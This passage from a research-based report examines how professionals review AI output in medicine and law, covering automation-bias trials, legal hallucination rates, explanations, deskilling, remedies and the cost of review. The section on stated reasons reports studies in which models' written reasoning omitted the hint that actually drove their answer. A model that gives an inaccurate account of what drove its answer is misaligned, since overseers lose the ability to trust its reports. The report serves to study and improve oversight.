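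Doctors offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These figures are averages over all six cases, but only three had flawed advice, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

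The trial had no group without advice, so the gap may reflect both good advice helping the first group and bad advice misleading the second. Only the second effect is automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which incorrect advice reduced the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below baseline, so wrong advice can be worse than none. The review also links automation bias to how hard an answer is to verify, and reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

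Experience helps professionals catch a model's errors, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a product with such a high error rate, and nobody knows whether readers would be more or less alert if errors were rarer.

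Some experiments report much smaller effects, partly because they measure them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their judgement. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, which could not show automation bias.

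*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both figures. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with passages from its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse. In 17 of 736 decisions, about 2%, a doctor gave up a correct answer when the model was wrong. Those 17 were 35% of the 48 decisions in which the doctor had been right and the model wrong. The 2% indicates how often patients might be harmed, and the 35% measures how well the doctors resisted bad advice. If a hospital changed to a worse model, the first figure would rise even if its doctors were equally careful.

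### Lawyers and judges

The evidence from law is more limited. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI. Williams argues that lawyers can't know how much to rely on a tool without evidence of how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how easily they can be detected, and that existing research barely describes any of the three. Courts instead prescribe training, checklists and human review.

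The best-known experiment is a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026, first released in 2025). They gave 127 law students six assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Students worked without AI, with o1-preview or with Vincent AI. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before its answer. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and writes from them.

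LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that the quality of students' work improved on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. The finished work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI, about the same number as without AI. If the assignments were split evenly among the three conditions, each had roughly 250, so even 11 hallucinations is a small number.

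These counts include only errors that remained after the students had finished. If o1-preview had made 100 errors, the students would have caught 89, and if it had made 12, they would have caught one. The experiment measures the quality of the work a student and a tool produce together, not how well the student reviews the tool's output. An experiment with planted errors, like the one in Pakistan, could measure the student's reviewing separately.

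Practising lawyers have mostly described their experience in interviews. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender recalls asking about temporary insanity in Missouri. The research tools typically give a plausible account of the law and cite a real case that does not contain what they attribute to it. LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI* reports on a University of Wollongong study of what its researchers call "verification drift". People started out cautious but came to trust the polished answers. Checking them was tiring and sometimes took more time than the tool had saved.

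*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the one very large experiment on judges, though it was not designed to test whether they catch errors. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to get an assistant called JudgeGPT with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. They estimate that courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year in a district with a typical share of judges in the first group. Appeals fell slightly, which is reassuring but weak evidence about errors, because a litigant who doesn't notice a mistake in a ruling has no reason to appeal against it.

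Older evidence suggests that judges are open to this kind of influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, cites controlled experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring, meaning that a number they saw first pulled their later estimates towards it. If the AI Arbitrator's draft awarded the roofer $24,000, the human arbitrator might settle on a figure near that even after reading the documents carefully.

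### How often legal research tools are wrong

A reviewer's task also depends on how many errors there are to catch. Two Stanford studies provided early estimates. The first tested general chatbots from 2023 on questions about court cases and found hallucinations in 58% to 88% of answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The second, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested research products that retrieve documents before answering. Suppliers had advertised these products as avoiding hallucinations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*.

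More recent tests cover other products and use other measures. In July 2025, the model-evaluation company Vals AI compared three specialised legal tools with ChatGPT and with lawyers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three general assistants 60 cases on Indian contract law and counted the wrong answers the assistants presented with high confidence.

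| Test | What it counted | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, tools from May 2024 | Answers with a hallucination | Lexis+ AI 17%, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research 33%, GPT-4 43% |
| Vals AI, tools from July 2025 | Accurate answers | Legal tools 78% to 81%, ChatGPT 80%, lawyers 69% |
| John and colleagues, 2026 | Wrong answers given with high confidence | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) 6.7%, Perplexity 15.0%, Meta AI 31.7% |

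The rows don't form a trend. Vals AI did not test the Lexis or Westlaw products, so its results can't show whether they have improved. ChatGPT searched the web in that test, which probably explains why it kept up with the specialised tools. The 6.7% in the last row is four cases out of 60, and it leaves out errors that ChatGPT made with less confidence. The Indian test also centred on a change in the law, and Meta AI often applied the old rules. Lawyers can expect more errors where the law has changed, and with local law. LLRX cites a study in which general models hallucinated on 45% of questions about Los Angeles and 61% of those about Sydney.

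Stanford's percentages combine invented sources with real sources that don't support the claim, which are harder to catch. As tools that retrieve real documents replace general chatbots, real sources cited for the wrong point are likely to make up more of the remaining errors. The ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem?* describes one such error, in which a tool cited a real opinion from a California appeal court without mentioning that the state's supreme court had reversed it. A lawyer who read only the text of the opinion would miss the error, because the text would match the tool's description.

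Such errors still occur in commercial products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the Stanford tests covered older versions, but it also cites *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool.

### What explanations add

Most tools give reviewers something to check an answer against. The four common kinds have different strengths.

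| What the reviewer sees | What it lets her do | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source passages | Compare the answer with a text the model did not write | The passage is on the right topic but doesn't prove the answer |
| Stated reasons | Look for a gap in the argument | The reasons may not be what produced the answer |
| A probability or confidence rating | Decide which cases to check first | The number may not match how often the answer is right |
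| Highlighted inputs | Find the important part of a long document | She may skip what isn't highlighted |

An influential trial from before hospitals widely used language models gave a discouraging result for highlighting what influenced a model's answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed written cases with chest X-rays to 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease was the cause of the patient's breathing failure. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. A good image-reading model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

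The researchers also built biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were at least 80 years old. These models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 95% range for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heatmaps, so the heatmaps may have helped a little or not at all. The heatmaps visibly marked something irrelevant to the disease, but most clinicians evidently didn't notice.

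Source passages look more promising, because a doctor can read them and judge for herself. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors rated whether each passage supported the model's answer before making their final choice. The table shows what the doctors did when they had disagreed with the model.

| Situation | Doctor saw a supporting passage | Doctor saw no supporting passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
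| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer when they judged that no passage supported it. When they thought a passage did support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. These doctors could review the basis for the recommendation, as FDA's criterion for exempt software requires, and reviewing it seems to have persuaded them that the wrong answer was right. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the drug suits the patient. Chanda's group also cite research in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, increased people's trust in an answer, though those people were not experts.

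The 35% is based on so few decisions that its 95% range runs from 17% to 53%. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so a doctor who was already having second thoughts may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. Her doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. No group saw answers without passages, so the experiment can't show whether removing the passages would have protected anyone.

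Some confidence ratings are much more reliable than others. In the Indian contract test, Meta AI rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average but was confidently wrong in nearly a third of cases. LLRX reports that the Stanford study of general chatbots found no correlation between expressed confidence and accuracy. The probabilities from Decision2Care, the system for emergency patients, were much more reliable in its designers' tests. Buyers therefore need to audit a tool's confidence figures separately. If a tool marks 300 answers as 90% certain, about 270 of them should be right.

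The main evidence on highlighting is about speed. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students work on complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting reduced the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas the summary made no difference. Students given both saved less time than those given only highlighting. Highlighting also keeps the original words in view, so a highlighting error doesn't present the reader with a false statement.

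Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words the model had weighted most heavily cut their time per document from 148 to 83 seconds and increased their trust in the summaries. This is a gain if the summaries were good, but reviewers who trust the software more and spend less time on each document may also miss more errors, and a test of speed can't rule that out.

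### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Written reasons are the easiest kind of model explanation to read, but the hardest to verify. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. A reviewer can catch factual errors in the reasons but can't tell by reading them whether the model would have given the same answer for other reasons.

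Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. They first record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, say B. They then ask again, adding that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model now consistently answers C, the hint must have caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor.

A model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the remaining cases, the models typically produced an ordinary-looking argument for the hinted answer. Both models are now old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

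The result also depends on how hard the hint is to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test later in 2025 with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing. The written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. So a model's stated reasons are probably more trustworthy when the task requires several written steps, such as calculating a limitation period, than when the model could reach the answer at once. A model can make many judgements about people, such as whether an account "sounds unreliable", without any written steps.

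Suppose a benefits office's model recommends refusing a claim because the medical evidence is out of date. The reviewer checks the dates, finds that the newest letter is two years old, and agrees. But the claimant's poor written English may have caused the recommendation. The stated reason is true, so reading it more carefully won't reveal this. To test for it, the office would have to correct the English without changing the facts and run the step again. It could also check whether the model accepts other claims with equally old letters.

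Tests like these belong in an audit, because a reviewer has no time to rerun every case. They don't rely on anything the model writes about itself, and neither did the removal of test results in the evaluation of Decision2Care.

A reviewer who sees only a model's reasons for its answer should treat them like an advocate's argument. The reasons can point her to evidence that she can check. A bad argument is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but a good argument is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can write one for either side.

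### Do professionals lose their skills?

Reviewers need skill to recognise errors, and they may lose it if software does the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI studied there marks suspicious spots on the camera image and is not a language model.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

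The doctors may have got used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them, but this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients examined without AI may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than their earlier rate without it. A heavier workload or a change in patients could explain that more easily than a loss of unaided skill.

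A stronger study would switch the software on at randomly chosen centres and test the same doctors at intervals without it. Until then, the Polish result justifies monitoring doctors' unaided performance but does not prove deskilling.

A short-term experiment in law points the other way. Four professors at the University of Minnesota randomly assigned about 100 law students to summarise a set of legal materials with or without AI. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the AI group's summaries were 50% to 70% better. Both groups then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, attributed this to a firmer grasp of the legal framework, as quoted in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

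But a good summary at the start of one project is weak evidence about the effects of years of practice. A junior lawyer who has never had to find the relevant cases herself might not recognise when a tool has missed one. The Minnesota students also revised their memos with AI at the end. Weak memos tended to improve, while some strong ones got worse. The researchers suspect that AI was replacing careful thought, but part of the pattern could be chance, because memos that score unusually well the first time tend to score lower the next. Every student used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to rule this out.

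### Which remedies work?

A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the model's forms it without the model's influence, but she can still change it afterwards. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment and the pathology experts all answered first, and both groups then changed some right answers to wrong ones. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it was used as a first or a second opinion.

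The better argument for having doctors decide before they see the model's answer may be that it leaves a record. If a hospital stores each doctor's answers from before and after, an auditor can count how often doctors switch and how often they were right to. But the doctor has to do the whole task herself, so the model saves little time. A hospital could require this for only a random tenth of cases.

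In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a system that warns doctors when other models disagree with ChatGPT's advice. They gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating that three models from different families gave the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

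This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the rating models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. In practice, language models share much of their training text and may share mistakes, in which case the light would show green for a wrong answer. Doctors might then trust that answer more than they would without the light. A hospital could check for this by running the traffic light on errors its own model has made. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

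A hospital can also slip known errors into a reviewer's normal work, as the trials do, and measure how many she catches. Suppose it plants 40 over several months and a pharmacist catches 30, or 75%. If she corrected 60 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 80, and she missed about 20. With only 40 planted errors, the number missed could be anywhere from about 10 to 40. The estimate of 20 would also be too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

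Planting errors might keep reviewers alert as well, but none of the trials described here tested that. If a reviewer approved a planted error, the hospital would need a reliable way to remove it before it reached a patient, which is simple for an archived pathology report but risky for a live prescription.

General training doesn't seem to be enough, since the doctors in both of Qazi's trials had been taught about language models. But short, specific training does change how people use a tool. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students sitting an exam to no AI, optional AI, or optional AI with about ten minutes of training. Compared with untrained access, the training raised use from 26% to 41% and grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade. Access without training didn't improve grades.

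Mehmood and colleagues found that judges with tool-specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with general training. They also made more requests to improve or summarise a text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions. Encouraging this shift may be the most practical thing that training can do, because a judge can see at once whether a reworded sentence still means what she wrote, but has to redo the research to check an answer about the law.

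In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further off than without the pressure. Schwarcz advises lawyers to limit their use of AI when they are tired or close to a deadline, although that is when they are most likely to want it.

Some remedies would change the tool instead of the reviewer. Chanda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, software that warns users when its search found little, shows whether a passage proves the answer or is only on the same topic, and requires an explicit check before a doctor changes her mind.

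### When the model does better alone

In some experiments, the professional who reviews the model's output makes the result worse. In an early one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources (figures from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). In a later trial by the same group, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on treatment decisions, but the doctors took longer with it and were not clearly better than the model alone. In Everett's trial too, doctors and AI together did not outperform the AI alone.

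The counts that Chanda and colleagues publish make it possible to work out what different ways of combining the two would have achieved.

| Way of answering | Correct answers out of 736 |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Doctors after seeing the model's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always accepting the model's answer | 644 (87.5%) |
| Choosing correctly whenever the two disagree | 692 (94.0%) |

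The doctors would have done better if they had always deferred to the model. They lost most of the difference by keeping their own wrong answer when the model was right, which happened 61 times. They followed the model into an error 17 times. Telling doctors to be more sceptical, to counter automation bias, might therefore make them follow fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. The doctors still had something to contribute, because they knew the answer to 48 questions that the model got wrong (last row), but they had difficulty recognising which questions those were.

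These comparisons also favour the model because a written case gives it everything the exam's author thought relevant, in the same text the doctor reads. In a clinic, much of what matters, such as the pneumonia patient's allergy, may not be in the text until the doctor asks. Most randomised evidence still comes from written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. That study tested spoken consultations instead and also found signs of over-reliance. The study at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya took place during real visits, so its evidence is more direct.

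An average score treats all errors as equal. A model that is right more often than a doctor may still occasionally make an error that no doctor would, such as recommending a drug for a patient who has just died. Even a hurried reviewer would stop that error. *AI Consilium* reports that, across studies, clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures, although the size of the benefit varies and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

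A reviewer thus adds most at steps where she has information the model lacks, or where checking is much easier than doing the task, as with looking up a citation. When she reads the same short text as the model and is no more accurate, as with many pathology reports at the cancer registry, having her approve each answer could introduce as many errors as it removes. Her time would then be better spent reviewing a blind sample and the cases where the models disagree.

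## How does expert review fit into a working day?

Checking even a small blind sample takes time that a doctor or lawyer would otherwise spend on patients or clients. If each output takes two minutes to check, reviewing 1,000 outputs takes about 33 hours, most of a working week, and reviewing a 2% sample takes 40 minutes.

An expert probably needs about two minutes to check a short text. Checking 1,000 AI summaries would take 41 hours at the speed Nielsen and colleagues measured (148 seconds each), or 23 hours with highlighting (83 seconds each). The cancer registry takes one minute per report, so its yearly audit of 1,506 reports takes about 25 hours. Approving every output can't save time when checking an answer means doing the task again. For example, the registry would need more than 2,100 hours to approve the outputs for all 127,000 reports that reach the models, as long as it would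 take to read the reports without them.

### When checking cancels the time saved

For drafts, the average saving per case is roughly

time to write by hand − time to check the draft − (share of drafts that need correcting × time to correct one)

Suppose that a report takes 15 minutes to write, and that one draft in five needs ten minutes of correction, an average of two minutes per draft. A doctor who can check a draft in five minutes saves 15 − 5 − 2 = 8 minutes per report. If she compares every sentence with the patient's record and this takes 13 minutes, she saves nothing. If she instead checked only 2% of the drafts this thoroughly, she would find about four of the 200 or so that need correcting in every 1,000. The other 196 would go out uncorrected.

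*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a screen designed to make checking faster. The system drafts reports on how well people with conditions such as high blood pressure keep to their treatment. It shows each section of the draft beside a chart of the data behind it, and the doctor edits the text on the same page. It also labels each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. A case automatically becomes urgent if the patient has missed essential monitoring, such as daily blood pressure checks.

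Three doctors reviewed 24 reports, 14 of them urgent. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the text on average and raised one minor safety concern. Although writing such a report by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes, the doctors rated time saved at an average of 4.8 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant no change from this. They rated ease of finding information at 5.1, so even the layout designed for checking apparently helped very little.

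Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". Doctors are responsible for the report, so they verify all of it however accurate the draft is. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't establish it. The doctors rated the time saved but weren't timed, and they might have become faster with practice. The pilot also didn't compare them with doctors who felt less responsible. The result is consistent with findings from the clinics in Artsi's review, where staff with AI drafts spent about as long on their inboxes as before.

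Doctors can save time by checking less carefully, so a clinic that measures only minutes per message might mistake careless review for efficiency. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-written messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the doctors failed to find and fix all the errors, and 35% to 45% sent faulty messages without editing them.

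### What each kind of feedback records

| Form of feedback | Who gives it | What the organisation can record | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving or editing a draft | The professional on the case | The draft, the final text and the time between them | No edits may mean approval or haste, and an edit may be a matter of taste |
| Quick rating, such as a thumbs up | Anyone who uses the tool | One mark, perhaps with a comment | People with strong opinions respond most, and the mark doesn't identify the error |
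| Batch review | A small team, perhaps monthly | Ratings and likely causes for a set of outputs | The team doesn't know the patient or client |
| Second reader | A colleague who hasn't seen the first judgement | Two independent judgements | Both readers may miss the same error |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | A specialist | The specialist's answer and the reason for referral | Errors the model made confidently never reach the specialist |
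| Existing meeting | Doctors at a case conference, or a partner reviewing a file | A decision, if anyone writes it down | People discuss memorable cases more than common ones, and juniors may defer to seniors |

The software could prompt the doctor to label each edit with one click, using options such as "wrong", "missing", "style" and "new information", to separate errors from matters of taste. An unedited draft is harder to interpret. The time a doctor spent on it is a clue, but she may have approved it quickly because she knew the patient well, or left it open while she took a phone call. A second reader could check a few unedited drafts chosen at random.

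Reviewing in batches can help a team spot recurring errors, which is why Raab and colleagues' software collects feedback between batches. But the team may have to ask the doctor on the case whether an odd-looking sentence was correct, so it helps to hold the review while she still remembers the patient.

Reviewing cases in meetings takes little extra time, but the choice of cases can bias the review. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used staff training sessions to discuss cases in which a clinician had acted on a serious alert from an AI tool and care had improved. This was a sensible way to encourage staff to use the tool, but it would have been a badly biased audit because it left out the alerts that were wrong.

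### A model that checks the clinician

With Penda's tool, AI Consult, the clinician does the work and a language model, GPT-4o, checks her notes, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When a clinician moves on from an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model reviews the notes so far. It returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern, or red for a serious one. She can choose whether to read the advice in a yellow alert. A red alert appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues, but she can still reject the advice.

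Penda first considered running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take back. Penda also had to make the prompt less strict because it produced too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. Staff watched clinicians at work and found that slow software was delaying the advice, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

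Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians an AI decision-support tool. For the other half, the model ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. Doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which group each visit came from. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer treatment error in about every 14 visits.

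OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote more because of an alert could get a better rating without treating the patient any differently. The raters' agreement on what counted as an error was low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, did the rating, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when doctors did it. Using the model instead of doctors would have saved a great deal of expert time, but it would also have made the tool look considerably better.

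At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda sped up the software, coached its staff and told each clinician how they ranked against colleagues on this measure. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering some alerts, but red alerts still interrupted 35% of visits at the first check, down from 45%.

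The unresolved share measures agreement with the model, so a low figure isn't necessarily good. A clinician can clear an alert by correcting a mistake, adding a missing detail to the notes or accepting bad advice. The doctors still found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. A clinic could use the colours to choose which visits to review first, but it would be wrong to review only the red ones.

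*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, this time without added incentives to follow the alerts. Treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned trip to emergency care, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

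The trial therefore doesn't establish that patients benefited. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) presents the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures but notes that it was not statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The article also describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. His fast heart rate triggered a yellow alert, which the clinician could have ignored. It prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

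In the trial, a panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. In many of these, they probably should have followed more of it. A hospital that counted only complete rejections would miss most of the decisions its experts disagreed with.

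The tool took little of the clinicians' time. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, though visits with the tool tended to be slightly longer. The model cost about four cents per patient, excluding the coaching, the meetings and the work of the quality team, which could monitor more than 8,000 model calls a day.

### Narrowing 56,000 web pages

In the second case, models do the first reading and people are meant to judge what is left. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) examines the public websites of Germany's statutory health insurers. These sites explain diseases and tell members which treatments their insurer covers, so an outdated page can give someone false expectations. The 84 websites and sub-sites had 56,198 pages, too many for specialists to keep rereading.

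1. Fixed rules and a cheaper model set aside 37,983 pages as lower priority.
2. A model examined the other 18,215 pages more closely.
3. This produced 35,998 records, each about a passage that might need review.
4. Ordinary code searched for the quoted passages and found 31,347 of them on the captured pages.
5. The workflow sent 21,452 records to a queue for people to judge.

At two minutes per item, reviewing that queue would take 715 hours. Ten minutes seems more realistic for checking a legal or medical statement against its source. At that rate, the review would take nearly 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Möller reports no results from human reviewers, so the number of real errors in the queue is unknown.

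To test the lower-priority pile, Möller had another model read 300 of its pages, deliberately including more of the risky kinds. It flagged 100 of them, 42 as serious candidates for review. Because the sample was not random, the result doesn't show that a third of the whole pile needs review, but pages clearly can't be assumed correct just because they are in that pile.

Two models labelled 182 flagged cases and agreed on 76% of them. An organisation short of staff could have people review only the 44 disagreements, but this would be risky because both models can make the same mistake. For example, if the law on a benefit changed after an insurer wrote its page and developers trained both models, the page and the models could all give the old rule.

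Grouping similar records may be a better way to save time. Möller sorts many of them into 290 recurring patterns. One pattern covers 1,874 records of possible problems with health advertising law on 67 websites. A lawyer could settle the common legal question once, and less specialised staff could then apply the answer to each page. For follow-up, Möller suggests recording each case's assigned owner, source-check result and final outcome.

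### What keeps a review going

*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, includes time and authority in its definition of meaningful human control. It also cites a World Health Organization warning that adding AI to overburdened clinics without adjusting workloads will not produce meaningful oversight. Forty minutes of review is a twelfth of an eight-hour day. If a hospital adds it to a full clinic, the doctor has to take the time from her patients or her evening, and she will probably end up skipping the review. The hospital should put the time on the rota and arrange cover for her. A law firm could lower a partner's target for billable hours by the same amount.

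The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the system. If she finds that summaries are omitting allergies, she should be able to switch that step off the same day without waiting for a committee or the supplier. The hospital then needs staff who can still write summaries themselves. It could also decide in advance to pause the tool after, for example, two dangerous omissions in a week. A rule this strict will sometimes stop a good tool by chance, which is more acceptable when the tool recommends drugs than when it writes letters about parking.

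Each correction needs a named person responsible for it. When a summary omits an allergy that appears only in an old letter, the fault could lie with the supplier's model, the hospital's search settings or a prompt that a senior doctor wrote. If nobody is in charge of finding the cause, the supplier, the hospital and the doctor can each reasonably assume that someone else is doing it.

Reviewers who never hear what happened to their comments have little reason to keep making them. A reply can be as short as "we changed the prompt on Tuesday" or "we left this alone because the change caused more false warnings". Penda gathered comments from its clinicians through surveys and discussions, and used them to stop the tool recommending tests that its clinics couldn't do. This didn't persuade every clinician, and towards the end of the first study, those who left the most alerts unresolved were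 starting to leave more unresolved again.

### Who pays?

The organisation that benefits from expert review often doesn't pay for the reviewer's time. A hospital that is paid per visit loses income while a doctor checks outputs, but her corrections may improve the supplier's product. The hospital could reasonably ask the supplier to lower its price or fund some of the reviewing time.

Review is also much more expensive per output for a small clinic. Forty minutes a day over 225 working days is 150 hours a year, or $15,000 if an expert's hour costs $100. That is about seven cents per output for a hospital that produces 1,000 outputs a day, but about $1.33 for a clinic that produces 50 and reviews the same daily sample. The clinic can't shrink the sample much without losing precision. Several small clinics could share one audit if they used the same model version, prompts and settings, though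 each would still need to check for problems with its own records.

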